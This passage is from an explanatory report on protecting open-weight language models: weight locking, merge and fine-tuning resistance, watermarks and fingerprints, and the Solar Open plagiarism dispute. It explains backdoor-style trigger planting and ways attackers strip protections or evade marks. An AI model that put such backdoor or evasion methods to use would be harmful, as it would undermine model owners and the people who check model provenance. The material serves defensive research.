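Cryptography can in principle remove the need to trust the chip. With homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates directly on encrypted numbers and gets an encrypted answer. In secure multi-party computation, the owner and the user calculate the answer together without showing each other the weights or the question. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* that these methods take orders of magnitude more time and resources than normal use, which makes them impractical for large language models. One system they cite, PUMA, took about five minutes to produce one token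 (a word or part of one) with a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an unprotected model of that size took 0.03 seconds.

Casper and colleagues conclude that homomorphic encryption and hardware locking, which ties a model to particular devices, are useful only in niche cases. They argue that models released with these methods are not really open-weight, because users can't run the whole model independently. They see a use for both methods in staged releases, where the developer watches how people use a model before publishing its weights.

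### Weights that run slowly

With TaylorMLP, the method in *Taylor Unswift*, the developer publishes a version of the model that anyone can run, but replaces some of the original weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series. A Taylor series is a sum that approximates a curve more closely as it gains terms. The extra terms slow the model down by design. Users can try the slow version on private data, then ask the developer for the original weights if they want full speed.

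Wang and colleagues tested three models and found almost no loss of accuracy. Llama-3-8B's average score on four tests stayed at 0.440, while Mistral-7B's fell from 0.461 to 0.460 and Phi-2's from 0.388 to 0.386. Llama ran 4.3 times slower, Mistral 8.7 times and Phi-2 3.9 times. A 500-token answer from Llama would take about 67 seconds instead of 16.

They also tried to restore the hidden weights by replacing them with random numbers and retraining the model, which left Mistral with an average score of 0.078. They concluded that the originals were safe, but they had tested only attackers who discard the published coefficients and start again. Yang and colleagues worked from the coefficients and recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights in six models, to within 1% of their true values. The largest model had 13 billion weights and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor,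 at an estimated cost of $0.22.

Yang and colleagues point out that a developer who discovers a flaw in any method of this type can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded. They recommend that designers define exactly what an attacker must be unable to do, prove where possible that the method prevents it, and invite people to attack the method before anyone relies on it.

### Weights that resist merging

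Models can be made merge-resistant because different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, a tiny model that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 multiplies it by 6 overall. Its owner can change these weights to 20 and 0.3 without affecting any answer. A related model with weights of 2.2 and 2.8 multiplies by 6.16. Merging it with the original by averaging their weights gives 2.1 and 2.9, which multiply to 6.09, close to the result of both models. Merging it with the altered version gives 11.1 and 1.55, which multiply to 17.2, so the merge is ruined.

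In *Disrupting Model Merging*, Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) applied this idea to models for classifying images and text and for generating images. They call their method, PaRaMS, the first proactive defence against merging. Later that year, in *Model Unmerging*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported that an attacker could often restore up to 95% of a merged model's performance despite PaRaMS. Their stronger method, MergeLock, cut the merged model's performance by more than 95% in most of their tests. The owner can give authorised users a key that makes the model mergeable again.

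Less than a year after MergeLock appeared, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, undid the protection from both methods and from a third, MergeBarrier. They merged fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-7B, one of them protected, and measured how well the merged model did the protected model's task. The table shows the average score across tests of instruction following, mathematics and programming. Without protection, the average was 49.1.

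| Defence | Score with the defence | Score after the attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| PaRaMS | 3.1 | 48.9 |
| MergeLock | 2.3 | 49.0 |
| MergeBarrier | 15.8 | 47.1 |

The attacker did not need to know which defence the owner had used, or which models had one. Combining defences didn't help much. With all three applied to an image model, the score was 4% before the attack and 61% after it, compared with 67% for an unprotected merge.

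Guo and colleagues trace the weakness to how little fine-tuning changes a model. In the protected weights, the part that came from fine-tuning was typically hundreds of times smaller than the part inherited from the public base model. They therefore propose a defence that pushes some weights further from the base during fine-tuning. On the same image model, it limited the score after their attack to 27% and lowered the protected model's own accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.1%. So far, the defence has been tested only against the attack it was designed to stop.

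In *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) also train models to resist merging. Merging usually shrinks each model's changes to the base model, so their method, TRAP², trains a model to work when its changes are at full strength and to fail when they are weaker or stronger. It works on adapters, which many people share on hubs without the base model. The older methods don't suit adapters. In the team's tests, PaRaMS hardly affected merging, and MergeLock ruined the adapter even before merging.

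With TRAP² protection, average accuracy on eight image tasks was 88.1%. When Jang and colleagues combined one protected adapter with seven ordinary ones by simple addition, accuracy on the protected task averaged 23%, compared with 48% without protection and 42% for the base model with no adapter. Further training on examples from the task raised accuracy to only 45% with protection, compared with 57% without it. They saw a similar collapse when merging Llama-3.1-8B adapters for mathematics. These are good results, but they come from the method's designers, as MergeLock's did in 2025.

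### Weights that resist fine-tuning

Most work on preventing fine-tuning comes from safety researchers who want to stop people from retraining a model for harmful purposes. An owner could use the same methods to discourage derivatives, but the methods have a poor record. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people can reverse some of these protections by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

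In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier methods meant to keep models from relearning dangerous biology. All ten failed under ordinary fine-tuning once the researchers varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A designer who tests only one rate can easily conclude that a defence works when the rate was just badly chosen.

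Rosati and colleagues' own method made training collapse at every rate they tried, when they applied it strongly enough. It worked on models of up to 20 billion weights and changed scores on general tests by about one point at most. But they also proved that an informed attacker can undo it, along with a broad class of similar methods, by accepting only a linear increase in model size. They recommend the approach for preventing accidental misuse but do not expect it to stop a determined opponent.

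*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) describes a way to make fine-tuning require far more memory or computation, rather than trying to make it fail. The method replaces part of each layer with a chain of roughly 140 to 150 small steps that imitates the original. When the model is only answering questions, it can discard each intermediate result as soon as it has used it, but during training the computer has to keep those results or calculate them again. The chain therefore adds little work when the model answers questions and a great deal when someone trains it.

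In fine-tuning tests on the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the locked version needed 4.8 times as much training text as the original to reach the same result, which was the locked version's best. Each piece of text also took a third more computation, so the locked version needed at least 4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4 times as much computation in total. It never matched the original's best result. Locking also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 40.3% to 36.8% before any fine-tuning, though a longer locking process narrowed the gap on some measures.

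The slowdown depends on how the model is used. With the strongest lock on Qwen3-8B, prompts of about 33,000 tokens took 1.22 times as long to process, and prompts of about 1,000 tokens took 2.35 times as long. Owners can choose a weaker lock that slows the model less.

Sakamoto and colleagues assume that attackers know exactly how the lock works, which makes their tests more convincing than most. None of the attacks they tried made it possible to fine-tune the locked model with little compute. Converting it back into an ordinary model took about as much compute as locking it. However, only one person has to do this, because they can then post the unlocked weights for everyone else.

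### What honest users can still do

| Measure | Running the model | Fine-tuning and merging | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Anywhere | Both possible | Time to check the hashes |
| Encrypted file | Anywhere, with the key | Both possible | Getting the key |
| Protected hardware | On approved machines | Only if the owner's software allows it | Special hardware and reliance on the owner's key server |
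| TaylorMLP | Anywhere | Difficult without the original weights | Answers 4 to 9 times slower |
| Merge-resistant weights | Anywhere | Fine-tuning possible, merging fails | Failed merges |
| Apple's locked weights | Anywhere | Fine-tuning at least 6.4 times dearer | Some accuracy and speed |

Altered weights mostly burden people who follow the rules. A hospital that fine-tunes Apple's locked model with permission bears more of that burden than a copier, who can wait for someone to post an unlocked version. Merge resistance also harms people who never agreed to it, because a TRAP² adapter often damages the abilities that other models bring to a merge. A hobbyist who adds one to a merge may spend days looking for the fault. Jang and colleagues suggest that owners state in the model's documentation that it may not work in merges, which is fair to users but also warns copiers.

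These methods also don't prevent renaming. The Llama3-V team could have presented a merge-resistant or tuning-resistant model as its own, since it would have run normally under any name. For an academic group that mainly wants credit, altering the weights would discourage users who might cite the model without stopping anyone from claiming it. Signing the release and recording hashes during training would take the group an afternoon and leave users free to build on the model.

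Companies that sell weights have a stronger reason to accept restrictions, but altered versions are risky to build a business on. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) discusses models that people could run but not practically modify, and concludes that the only widely deployed way to achieve this is to keep the weights private. A company that must deliver weights to a customer's site can use protected hardware, if the customer agrees to run them on approved machines and accepts that the owner may one day refuse the decryption key.

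## Watermarks planted in the weights

A watermark lets the owner recognise a model even after someone has renamed it and altered every file, without stopping people from running or changing it. MiniCPM's ability to read bamboo characters served this purpose by accident, but owners who lack such a distinctive trait have to plant a mark themselves. They can write a string of bits into the weights, teach the model secret answers to certain questions, or give its text a slight statistical bias. All of these marks are easy to find in an unaltered copy, but they are often erased by fine-tuning and merging, which honest users do routinely.

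### Bits written into the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, described what they believed was the first watermark for a neural network. The owner chooses a string of bits and a secret table of random numbers, X, with one row for each bit and one column for each weight that will carry the mark. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each weight wᵢ by the matching number in row j, adds up the results and looks at the sign:

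bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and bⱼ = 0 otherwise.

Any model with a layer of the right shape gives some string when read this way. To make the model give the chosen string, the owner adds a penalty during training. If E₀ is the error that training would normally reduce, it now reduces

E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w), where E_R(w) = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)].

Here yⱼ is the sum for bit j squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the mark matters compared with the model's real task. The penalty is close to zero when every sum has the right sign and is well away from zero.

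Suppose a layer had only three weights, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and the secret rows were (1, −2, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5, 1). The sums are 0.6 and 0.15, both positive, so the layer encodes the bits 1, 1. If the owner wants 1, 0, training can move the weights to 0.25, −0.1 and 0.28, which changes the sums to 0.59 and −0.02. A real layer has enough weights to satisfy hundreds of these conditions at once. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) explains that the bits can be recovered without error even though they share the same weights, because the random rows of X are nearly at right angles to each other.

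Uchida and colleagues put a 256-bit mark into a small image classifier. The marked model's error rate was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% without the mark, so the mark did not measurably reduce accuracy. They could still read every bit after fine-tuning the model, and after pruning 65% of the marked layer's weights. With 80% pruned, two bits were wrong. Nothing in fine-tuning specifically pushes the weights along the secret directions, so most of the sums that encode the bits keep their sign.

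Adding the mark to a finished model without retraining worked badly: the error rate had risen to 10.57% by the time all the bits were embedded. An owner therefore needs to plant this kind of mark during training or fine-tuning. Reading the mark also requires white-box access, so it doesn't help against someone who runs a copied model on their own server.

### How often an unrelated model matches by chance

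Because later changes can flip a few bits, an owner shouldn't insist on a perfect match. Suppose the mark has 64 bits and the owner accepts 56 or more. If each bit of an unrelated model matches with a probability of one half, independently of the others, the chance of a false positive is

P(at least 56 of 64) = Σₖ C(64, k) / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where k runs from 56 to 64 and C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 64. That is about 2.8 in ten billion. An owner who tested all 3.2 million models on Hugging Face would have less than a one in a thousand chance of getting even one false match.

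Lowering the threshold to 48 matching bits would raise the probability to about 3.9 in 100,000, and roughly 120 unrelated models on the hub would pass.

The calculation depends on the bits matching independently at random. This is safe to assume with Uchida and colleagues' random table as long as the owner fixed the table and the string without reference to the suspect model. For any given set of weights, each row of random numbers is then equally likely to give a positive or negative sum, whatever the other rows give.

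The assumption fails if somebody chooses the table after seeing the suspect's weights, because they can pick one that matches. Trying many tables and reporting the best result is a milder form of the same problem, and a thousand tries can make a false match up to a thousand times more likely. An owner can rule out both by recording a dated hash of the table and the string before release, as with the model files.

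### Secret questions and answers

A trigger watermark can be detected using only queries to the model. It is based on an attack called a backdoor, in which someone trains a model to misbehave whenever it sees a secret cue. In 2018 several research groups turned this into a way for owners to identify their image classifiers, and others later adapted it to language models.

In Instructional Fingerprinting, a well-known version from 2024, the owner fine-tunes a language model to give one fixed answer to eight triggers. The triggers and the answer are random strings. An unrelated model would practically never produce that answer, so even one correct response is strong evidence of copying. But the triggers look like gibberish, so someone running a copied model can refuse to answer them.

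Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, use ordinary questions instead, and thousands of them. (They call the marks fingerprints, but the owner plants them.) Their method works like this:

1. A language model writes the questions, such as "What is the official language of Germany?"
2. The owner's software checks how the unmarked model would begin its answer. It sets aside the likeliest tokens, which together make up 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. The model would normally say "German", so the planted answer might be "Deutsch".
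3. The owner fine-tunes the model on these pairs. To limit the damage, the owner mixes in some of the model's own ordinary text and keeps averaging the new weights with the original ones.
4. To test a suspect model, the owner asks the questions and counts the planted answers.

An unrelated model will sometimes answer "Deutsch" too, so a single match proves little and the owner has to rely on numbers. If the owner planted M pairs, chose each answer from k candidates and requires m matches, Nasery and colleagues show that the probability of a false positive is at most

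exp[−(2/M)(m − M/k)²].

With three candidates per answer, an unrelated model should match at most a third of the time. If the owner planted eight pairs and requires six matches, the formula guarantees only a false-positive rate below about 6%. With 1,024 pairs and 512 required matches, the limit is about 2 in 10²⁵, even though the owner requires a smaller share of matches. As with the bit string, this holds only if the random choices were secret and made without reference to the suspect model.

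Using plausible answers makes it possible to plant so many pairs. Nasery and colleagues planted 1,024 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. With "Deutsch"-style answers, the marked model averaged 61.1 on a set of standard tests, and 77% of the pairs survived the fine-tuning. With random answers to ordinary questions, it averaged 55.8, and only 9% survived. Training on random answers changes the model more, and those changes are easier to undo. The team planted up to 24,576 pairs without what they considered a significant loss of quality.

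A large supply of planted question-answer pairs is also useful because an owner may have to reveal a pair to convince other people, and anyone hosting a copy of the model can then block that question. Nasery and colleagues recommend assuming that each pair works only once. An owner with eight pairs could run out during a single dispute.

### A different mark for each recipient

To trace a leak like LLaMA's, an owner can mark each recipient's copy differently, as Uchida and colleagues suggested in 2017. The owner could use the same secret table for everyone and a different random string for each recipient.

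Suppose a company sends 1,000 customers copies of a model, each marked with its own 64-bit string, and one of the copies appears on a hub. The company reads the string from that copy and looks for a customer whose string matches it in at least 56 places. If the bits are still intact, the chance that any of the 999 innocent customers also matches is about 3 in ten million.

Trigger pairs can also identify recipients, even when the leaked model is only available through an API. The obvious method is to give each recipient a unique set of pairs, but Nasery and colleagues point out that recipients could defeat this by pooling their copies, asking each one the same question and discarding any answer on which the copies disagree.

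Nasery and colleagues therefore plant each question-and-answer pair in a random selection of copies, about 24% of them. To trace a leaked copy, the owner asks it all the questions and gives each recipient a point for every planted answer it returns that was also planted in that recipient's copy. With 2,048 pairs, a typical copy contains about 498. If one recipient leaks an unaltered copy, that recipient scores about 498 and everyone else about 121, because other copies share some of the same pairs by chance. In simulations with 2,048 recipients, the method almost always identified at least one member of a group of three who had pooled their copies, provided the owner used more than about 2,000 pairs. The researchers did not test what happens when such a group also fine-tunes the model.

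To use individual marks, the owner has to fine-tune a separate copy for each recipient and store the key to each mark. The owner also has to sign each copy separately, because the files no longer have the same hashes. Individual marks require a controlled release, because everyone who downloads a public model gets the same copy.

### A bias in the model's text

Text watermarks were designed to show that a model wrote a given passage. In the most common version, before the model picks each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

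If a quarter of the vocabulary is green each time, a 200-token text without the watermark should contain about 50 green tokens, give or take 6. A text with 80 is 4.9 standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance about 5 times in ten million. The formula is

z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/n),

where g is the share of green tokens in the text, γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green, and n is the number of tokens. It treats the tokens as independent, so repeated phrases have to be removed before counting.

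A company that runs its own model can apply the green list as the model generates text, but someone who downloads the weights can skip this step. To build the watermark into the weights, the owner trains the model to imitate a version of itself with the green list switched on, until it produces green tokens more often without any extra software. This is a form of distillation in which the owner's model is the teacher.

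The training can hurt models that already have a speciality. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *WAPITI*, tried three ways of putting a text watermark into a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned for mathematics. In every case its score on school maths problems fell almost to zero, and the mark was barely detectable. Their solution is to mark the general base model, subtract the unmarked base to find out what changed, and add that change to the fine-tuned model:

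marked fine-tune = fine-tune + λ (marked base − base).

This preserved the model's mathematical ability, and an owner with a dozen fine-tunes of the same base has to train the watermark only once.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for each possible next token. The change encodes several green lists and selects among them according to the meaning of the text so far, so a paraphrase tends to get the same list. To check a text, the owner compares how likely it is under the marked model and under the unmarked original. The method detected at least 99% of marked texts in tests that allowed 1% false alarms. However, the detection score has no fixed p-value, because unmarked texts from different sources typically score differently. An owner would have to measure how often the method wrongly flags each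 kind of text.

Text watermarks are imperfect evidence of copied weights because a model can pick one up by training on marked text, which is one way owners plant them. A developer who distilled a marked model through its API could therefore end up with the same bias without ever having the weights. Chen and colleagues cite a figure of about 320,000 samples for a model to absorb the mark, which a serious distillation project could easily collect. Secret questions are less ambiguous, since the developer would probably have to ask one by accident to learn its answer.

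### What ordinary changes do to a mark

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested how well text watermarks survive common changes to open models. They watermarked Llama-2-7B in several ways, altered it and had it write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table shows the share of passages in which they detected the watermark, using a detector that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts. They trained the green-list watermark into the model. GaussMark, the other method shown, adds secret random noise to some of the weights and looks for traces of it in the text.

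| Change to the marked model | Green list | GaussMark |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Half of the weights pruned | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Merge with 90% of the unmarked original | 4% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

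Quantization and pruning did little harm, probably because both are designed to keep the model's behaviour close to the original. Merging and fine-tuning did most of the damage. Fine-tuning only an adapter did less, leaving the green-list mark detectable in 52% of passages after 2,500 steps. Fine-tuning on mathematics also did less damage, at least when the researchers checked the mark on general text. Casper and colleagues cite this study when they warn that quantization, fine-tuning, merging and pruning can all make current watermarks undetectable. For text watermarks, the figures support that warning much better for merging and fine-tuning than for quantization and pruning.

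These figures are for detecting the mark in a single passage, but an owner who can query a suspect model can test many. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning, the detector flagged 22 of 100 passages, whereas it should flag about five from an unmarked model. If the false alarms are independent and really occur 5% of the time, the probability of flagging 22 or more by chance is about 4 in a billion. So even when the mark is too weak to trace a single passage, it can still identify the model from a hundred of them.

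The same group used this principle to build a watermark in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025). The model favours green tokens only when it is working in French. The owner asks 1,000 questions in French, joins the answers and counts the green tokens. If each answer has 200 tokens and 26% are green instead of 25%, the difference is undetectable in one answer but exceeds ten standard deviations over all 200,000 tokens. The team estimates that the queries cost about 20 cents.

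They compared this mark with Instructional Fingerprinting and with Nasery and colleagues' method, repeating each test five times. The table shows how many times they detected each mark in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Change to the marked model | 8 random triggers | 1,024 question pairs | French text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
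| 20% of the weights pruned | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Half of the weights pruned | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The pruning rows show results for Wanda. Another pruning method, SparseGPT, gave the same results for this model. The French watermark lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 0.63 to 0.62.

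The poor result for the 1,024 pairs is hard to reconcile with Nasery and colleagues' finding that 77% of them survived fine-tuning on Alpaca. Nasery and colleagues marked the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, while Gloaguen and colleagues marked the version trained to follow instructions. Their fine-tuning settings may also have differed. In both comparisons, the team's own method performed better.

How a model is deployed can also hide a watermark without changing the weights. When the Llama model had a standing instruction to acknowledge each question before answering, all five tests for the 1,024 pairs failed, probably because each planted answer is a single word at the start of a reply and the acknowledgment takes its place.

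### Why merging dilutes a mark

Let B stand for the weights of a base model, m for the changes that planted the mark and d for another developer's changes to the same base. A merge that takes a share a from the marked model gives

a(B + m) + (1 − a)(B + d) = B + a·m + (1 − a)·d.

Merging a marked model with an unmarked one built on the same base preserves the base weights in full but keeps only a fraction a of the mark, where a is the marked model's share of the merge. An equal merge keeps half of the mark, and merging the result equally with another unmarked model leaves a quarter.

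Merging affects each kind of mark differently. In a text watermark, the preference for green tokens weakens gradually, so the owner needs more text to detect it. A bit string can withstand some dilution because the owner reads only the sign of the sum for each bit. If the sum for one bit is 3 in the marked model and −2 in the other, an equal merge gives 0.5 and the bit is still right. If the marked model contributes only 30%, the sum is −0.5 and the bit flips. Once the mark has faded completely, about half of the bits still match by chance, as they would in any unrelated model.

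Triggers tend to fail suddenly, because a planted answer appears only while it remains the model's most likely one. In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged marked copies of Mistral-7B with Mistral's instruction-following version. For Chain&Hash, a method with ten triggers, the detection rate was 70% when the marked model made up 70% of the merge, 10% when it made up 60%, and zero in an equal merge. The rate for Instructional Fingerprinting was still 87.5% in an equal merge, but it also fell to zero when the marked share was 30%.

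Merging does not necessarily weaken a mark that both parents share. In the earlier example, Quill was an equal merge of two fine-tunes of the university's model, Heron. If the university had marked Heron before releasing it, both fine-tunes would have inherited the mark, and Quill would contain ½m + ½m = m, minus whatever the fine-tuning had erased. If only one of the fine-tunes, Heron-Law, had carried a mark, Quill would have kept half of it. People usually merge models from the same family, so a mark in a popular base model is less likely to be weakened by merging than one in a fine-tune.

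### Marks designed to last

ForgetMark marks a model by making it forget its answers to a chosen set of questions. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 500 harmless factual questions. They asked the model each question three times and kept the 100 it answered most confidently. They then trained an adapter to make the original answers very unlikely, mixing in nine times as many ordinary examples to protect the model's other abilities. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it the same questions and counts how many of the original answers are missing.

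The mark lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on 18 tasks from 0.640 to 0.631. Doubling the number of questions to 200 lowered accuracy to 0.593, so this method can't be scaled up as Nasery and colleagues' can. The mark survived merging well, and every question still worked in an equal merge with the Mistral model. When the marked model contributed only 30%, 89% of the questions worked, but at 20% only 11% did. With TIES, another merging method, detection stayed at 100% even when the marked model contributed 10%. This is surprising, so an owner should run the same test on an unmarked merge before relying on that result.

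Fine-tuning gradually restores the original answers. The share of questions that still showed the mark fell from 100% to 87% after 1,000 steps, 61% after 5,000 and 23% after 20,000.

A missing answer is also weaker evidence than a strange one, because an unrelated model may not know the fact, may word it differently or may reply in another language. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing questions with confident answers and setting the thresholds so that the unmarked models they tried raised almost no false alarms. In their tests, an unmarked Llama-3-8B gave the expected answers an average probability of 38%, compared with 66% for the unmarked Qwen model. A much weaker model could know so few of the answers that it looked marked.

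*KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on more than 300 short texts about the jobs, habits and relationships of six invented people in two families. An unrelated model has no way to know these details, so the owner gives a suspect model the first half of each text and measures how closely its continuation matches the original second half.

KinGuard's scores are not directly comparable with those of Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain&Hash. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama-2-7B marked with KinGuard scored 62%, while the two older methods scored zero. The older methods' score is the share of triggers that worked, while KinGuard's is the probability that a randomly chosen private text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control text. That probability should be about 50% for a model that has seen neither text. An unmarked Llama-2-7B scored 55%, so 62% is a weak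 signal. KinGuard did much better on Qwen2.5-7B, scoring between 92% and 100% after three kinds of fine-tuning.

An owner can also train a watermark to better withstand merging. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that temporarily merges the marked model with the unmarked original at each training step, in random proportions. Training then adjusts the marked model so that the merged model also prefers green tokens. Before merging, the mark was detected in 98.0% of English texts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 98.7% for an ordinary mark. After merging by a common method, its detection rate was higher than the ordinary mark's by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Training took about 48 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for the ordinary mark.

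Scharff and colleagues also merged pairs of fine-tunes of the marked model. Fine-tuning alone had cut detection to about 15–40%. When they merged a German fine-tune with a mathematical one, the merged model had a clearer mark than either parent, as the sum for Quill suggests it could. The improvement was consistent only with the specially trained mark, so the simple formula does not fully capture how fine-tuning damages an ordinary one.

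### What an owner has to do before release

The owner has to add the watermark before anyone else gets a copy of the model. An owner who marks version two can't trace copies of version one, and an unmarked copy in circulation can also make the mark useless in later versions. OpenStamp, for example, doesn't work for a model whose original weights are already public, because anyone could compare them with the marked weights and find the change.

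The owner also has to keep the questions, keys or tables secret and record a dated hash of them. Gloaguen and colleagues add that a watermark alone would not normally establish ownership, and that the owner would also need records such as training data and computing logs.

The type of mark should suit the access the owner expects to have. A bit string is enough for finding copies on a hub, where anyone can read the weights. If the likely problem is a company selling access to a renamed model, the owner needs questions or a text watermark. Some methods require more than plain answers. For example, one version of ForgetMark checks the probability of each reply, which many APIs don't provide.

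The owner should test the mark on altered copies before relying on it. The owner can quantize the model, fine-tune it on a public dataset and merge it with the unmarked original. Scharff and colleagues found that merging with the original weakened the mark more than a more complicated series of merges did in 93% of the settings they compared, so a mark that survives this simple test will usually survive the more complicated merges too. The owner should also run the detector on unmarked models of the same family, since a false positive there is the mistake most likely to harm an honest developer.

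It is hard to say how many developers take these precautions. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language model families released in 2025 and found no mention of watermarks or other ways of tracing a model. Some of these developers may have planted marks and kept quiet about them, as Mistral did until Miqu leaked.

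## Comparing two sets of weights

An investigator who can read two models' weights can look for copying even if nobody planted a watermark. But it is hard to know how similar two unrelated models usually are. Without that baseline, a similarity of 97% may not be evidence of copying, as a dispute in South Korea showed in January 2026.

### The Solar Open dispute

The Korean company Upstage entered Solar Open 100B, a language model with about 100 billion weights, in a government contest to build a national AI model. The five teams had to train their models from scratch, and one would drop out after the first evaluation in January. On January 1, Seok-hyun Ko, chief executive of another Korean company, Sionic AI, claimed that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko cited a 96.8% similarity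 between some of the two models' normalization weights.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it passes from layer to layer. Each layer rescales the list to keep the numbers in a manageable range, then multiplies each number by its own normalization weight. In Solar and GLM, each of these steps has 4,096 such weights. Developers usually start them all at 1, and in most models they stay positive.

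Ko compared the weights by cosine similarity. For two lists a and b,

cosine(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²).

Cosine similarity equals 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other. Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each list's own average, so it compares only how the numbers vary around their averages. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 2.98/3.02 = 0.987, because all six numbers are close to 1. After subtracting the averages, the lists become (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1). The correlation is −1 because the second list falls exactly where the first rises.

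Unrelated lists of positive numbers therefore tend to have a high cosine similarity. If the numbers in both lists vary randomly around their average by a fraction s of that average, the similarity is about 1/(1 + s²). A variation of 18% gives 0.97, so two unrelated models could easily produce Ko's figure.

Ko's company, Sionic AI, later reached the same conclusion. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* adds two comparisons that the original claim lacked, one with INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and one with Phi-3.5-MoE, a separate model from Microsoft.

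| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By cosine similarity, Phi looks closer to Solar and GLM than they do to each other. The 0.95 between Solar and GLM is an average over layers, and their most similar layer also reached 0.99. By correlation, only the real derivative stands out. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. If Upstage had copied GLM, layer 10 of Solar should resemble layer 10 of GLM more than layer 30 of GLM. But the average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for all other pairs, and the correlations were near zero for every pair.

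Fine-tuning changed more than 90% of the normalization weights in INTELLECT-3's first three layers, which makes the model a fair comparison. These changes were too small to disturb the pattern.

Upstage had already answered Ko on January 2. Its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government and streamed the event on YouTube, according to Digital Today. Ko apologised the next day for going public before checking further.

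Some of Kim's arguments were weaker than the training records. Kim said that the normalization weights make up only about 0.0004% of Solar, and that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. The small share is a good reason to distrust Ko's claim, but it doesn't show that the other weights are different, because Ko had not compared them. Kim also pointed out that only about 80,000 of the 196,000 tokens in Solar's vocabulary, or 41%, appear in GLM's, whereas related tokenizers usually share more than 70%. This suggests that Upstage built its own tokenizer, but someone who copies a model can replace its tokenizer and keep most of the weights.

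The two models do have similar designs. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to eight of 128 small networks, plus one that all tokens share. The report acknowledges that this design is close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Kim argued that a developer who trains a model from scratch can borrow an architecture but not trained weights.

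Normalization weights alone can't clear Upstage either, as Sionic AI also concludes. As with merge-resistant models, a copier can change the weights without changing the model's answers. The copier could destroy the correlation within minutes by multiplying each of the 4,096 normalization weights by a different random factor and dividing the weights that use its output by the same factor.

The checkpoints are much better evidence. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so its early checkpoints perform badly, while one built on GLM would perform well from the start. Anyone with an early Solar checkpoint could also compare it with GLM, using the more reliable tests described below.

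### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen-2.5 14B

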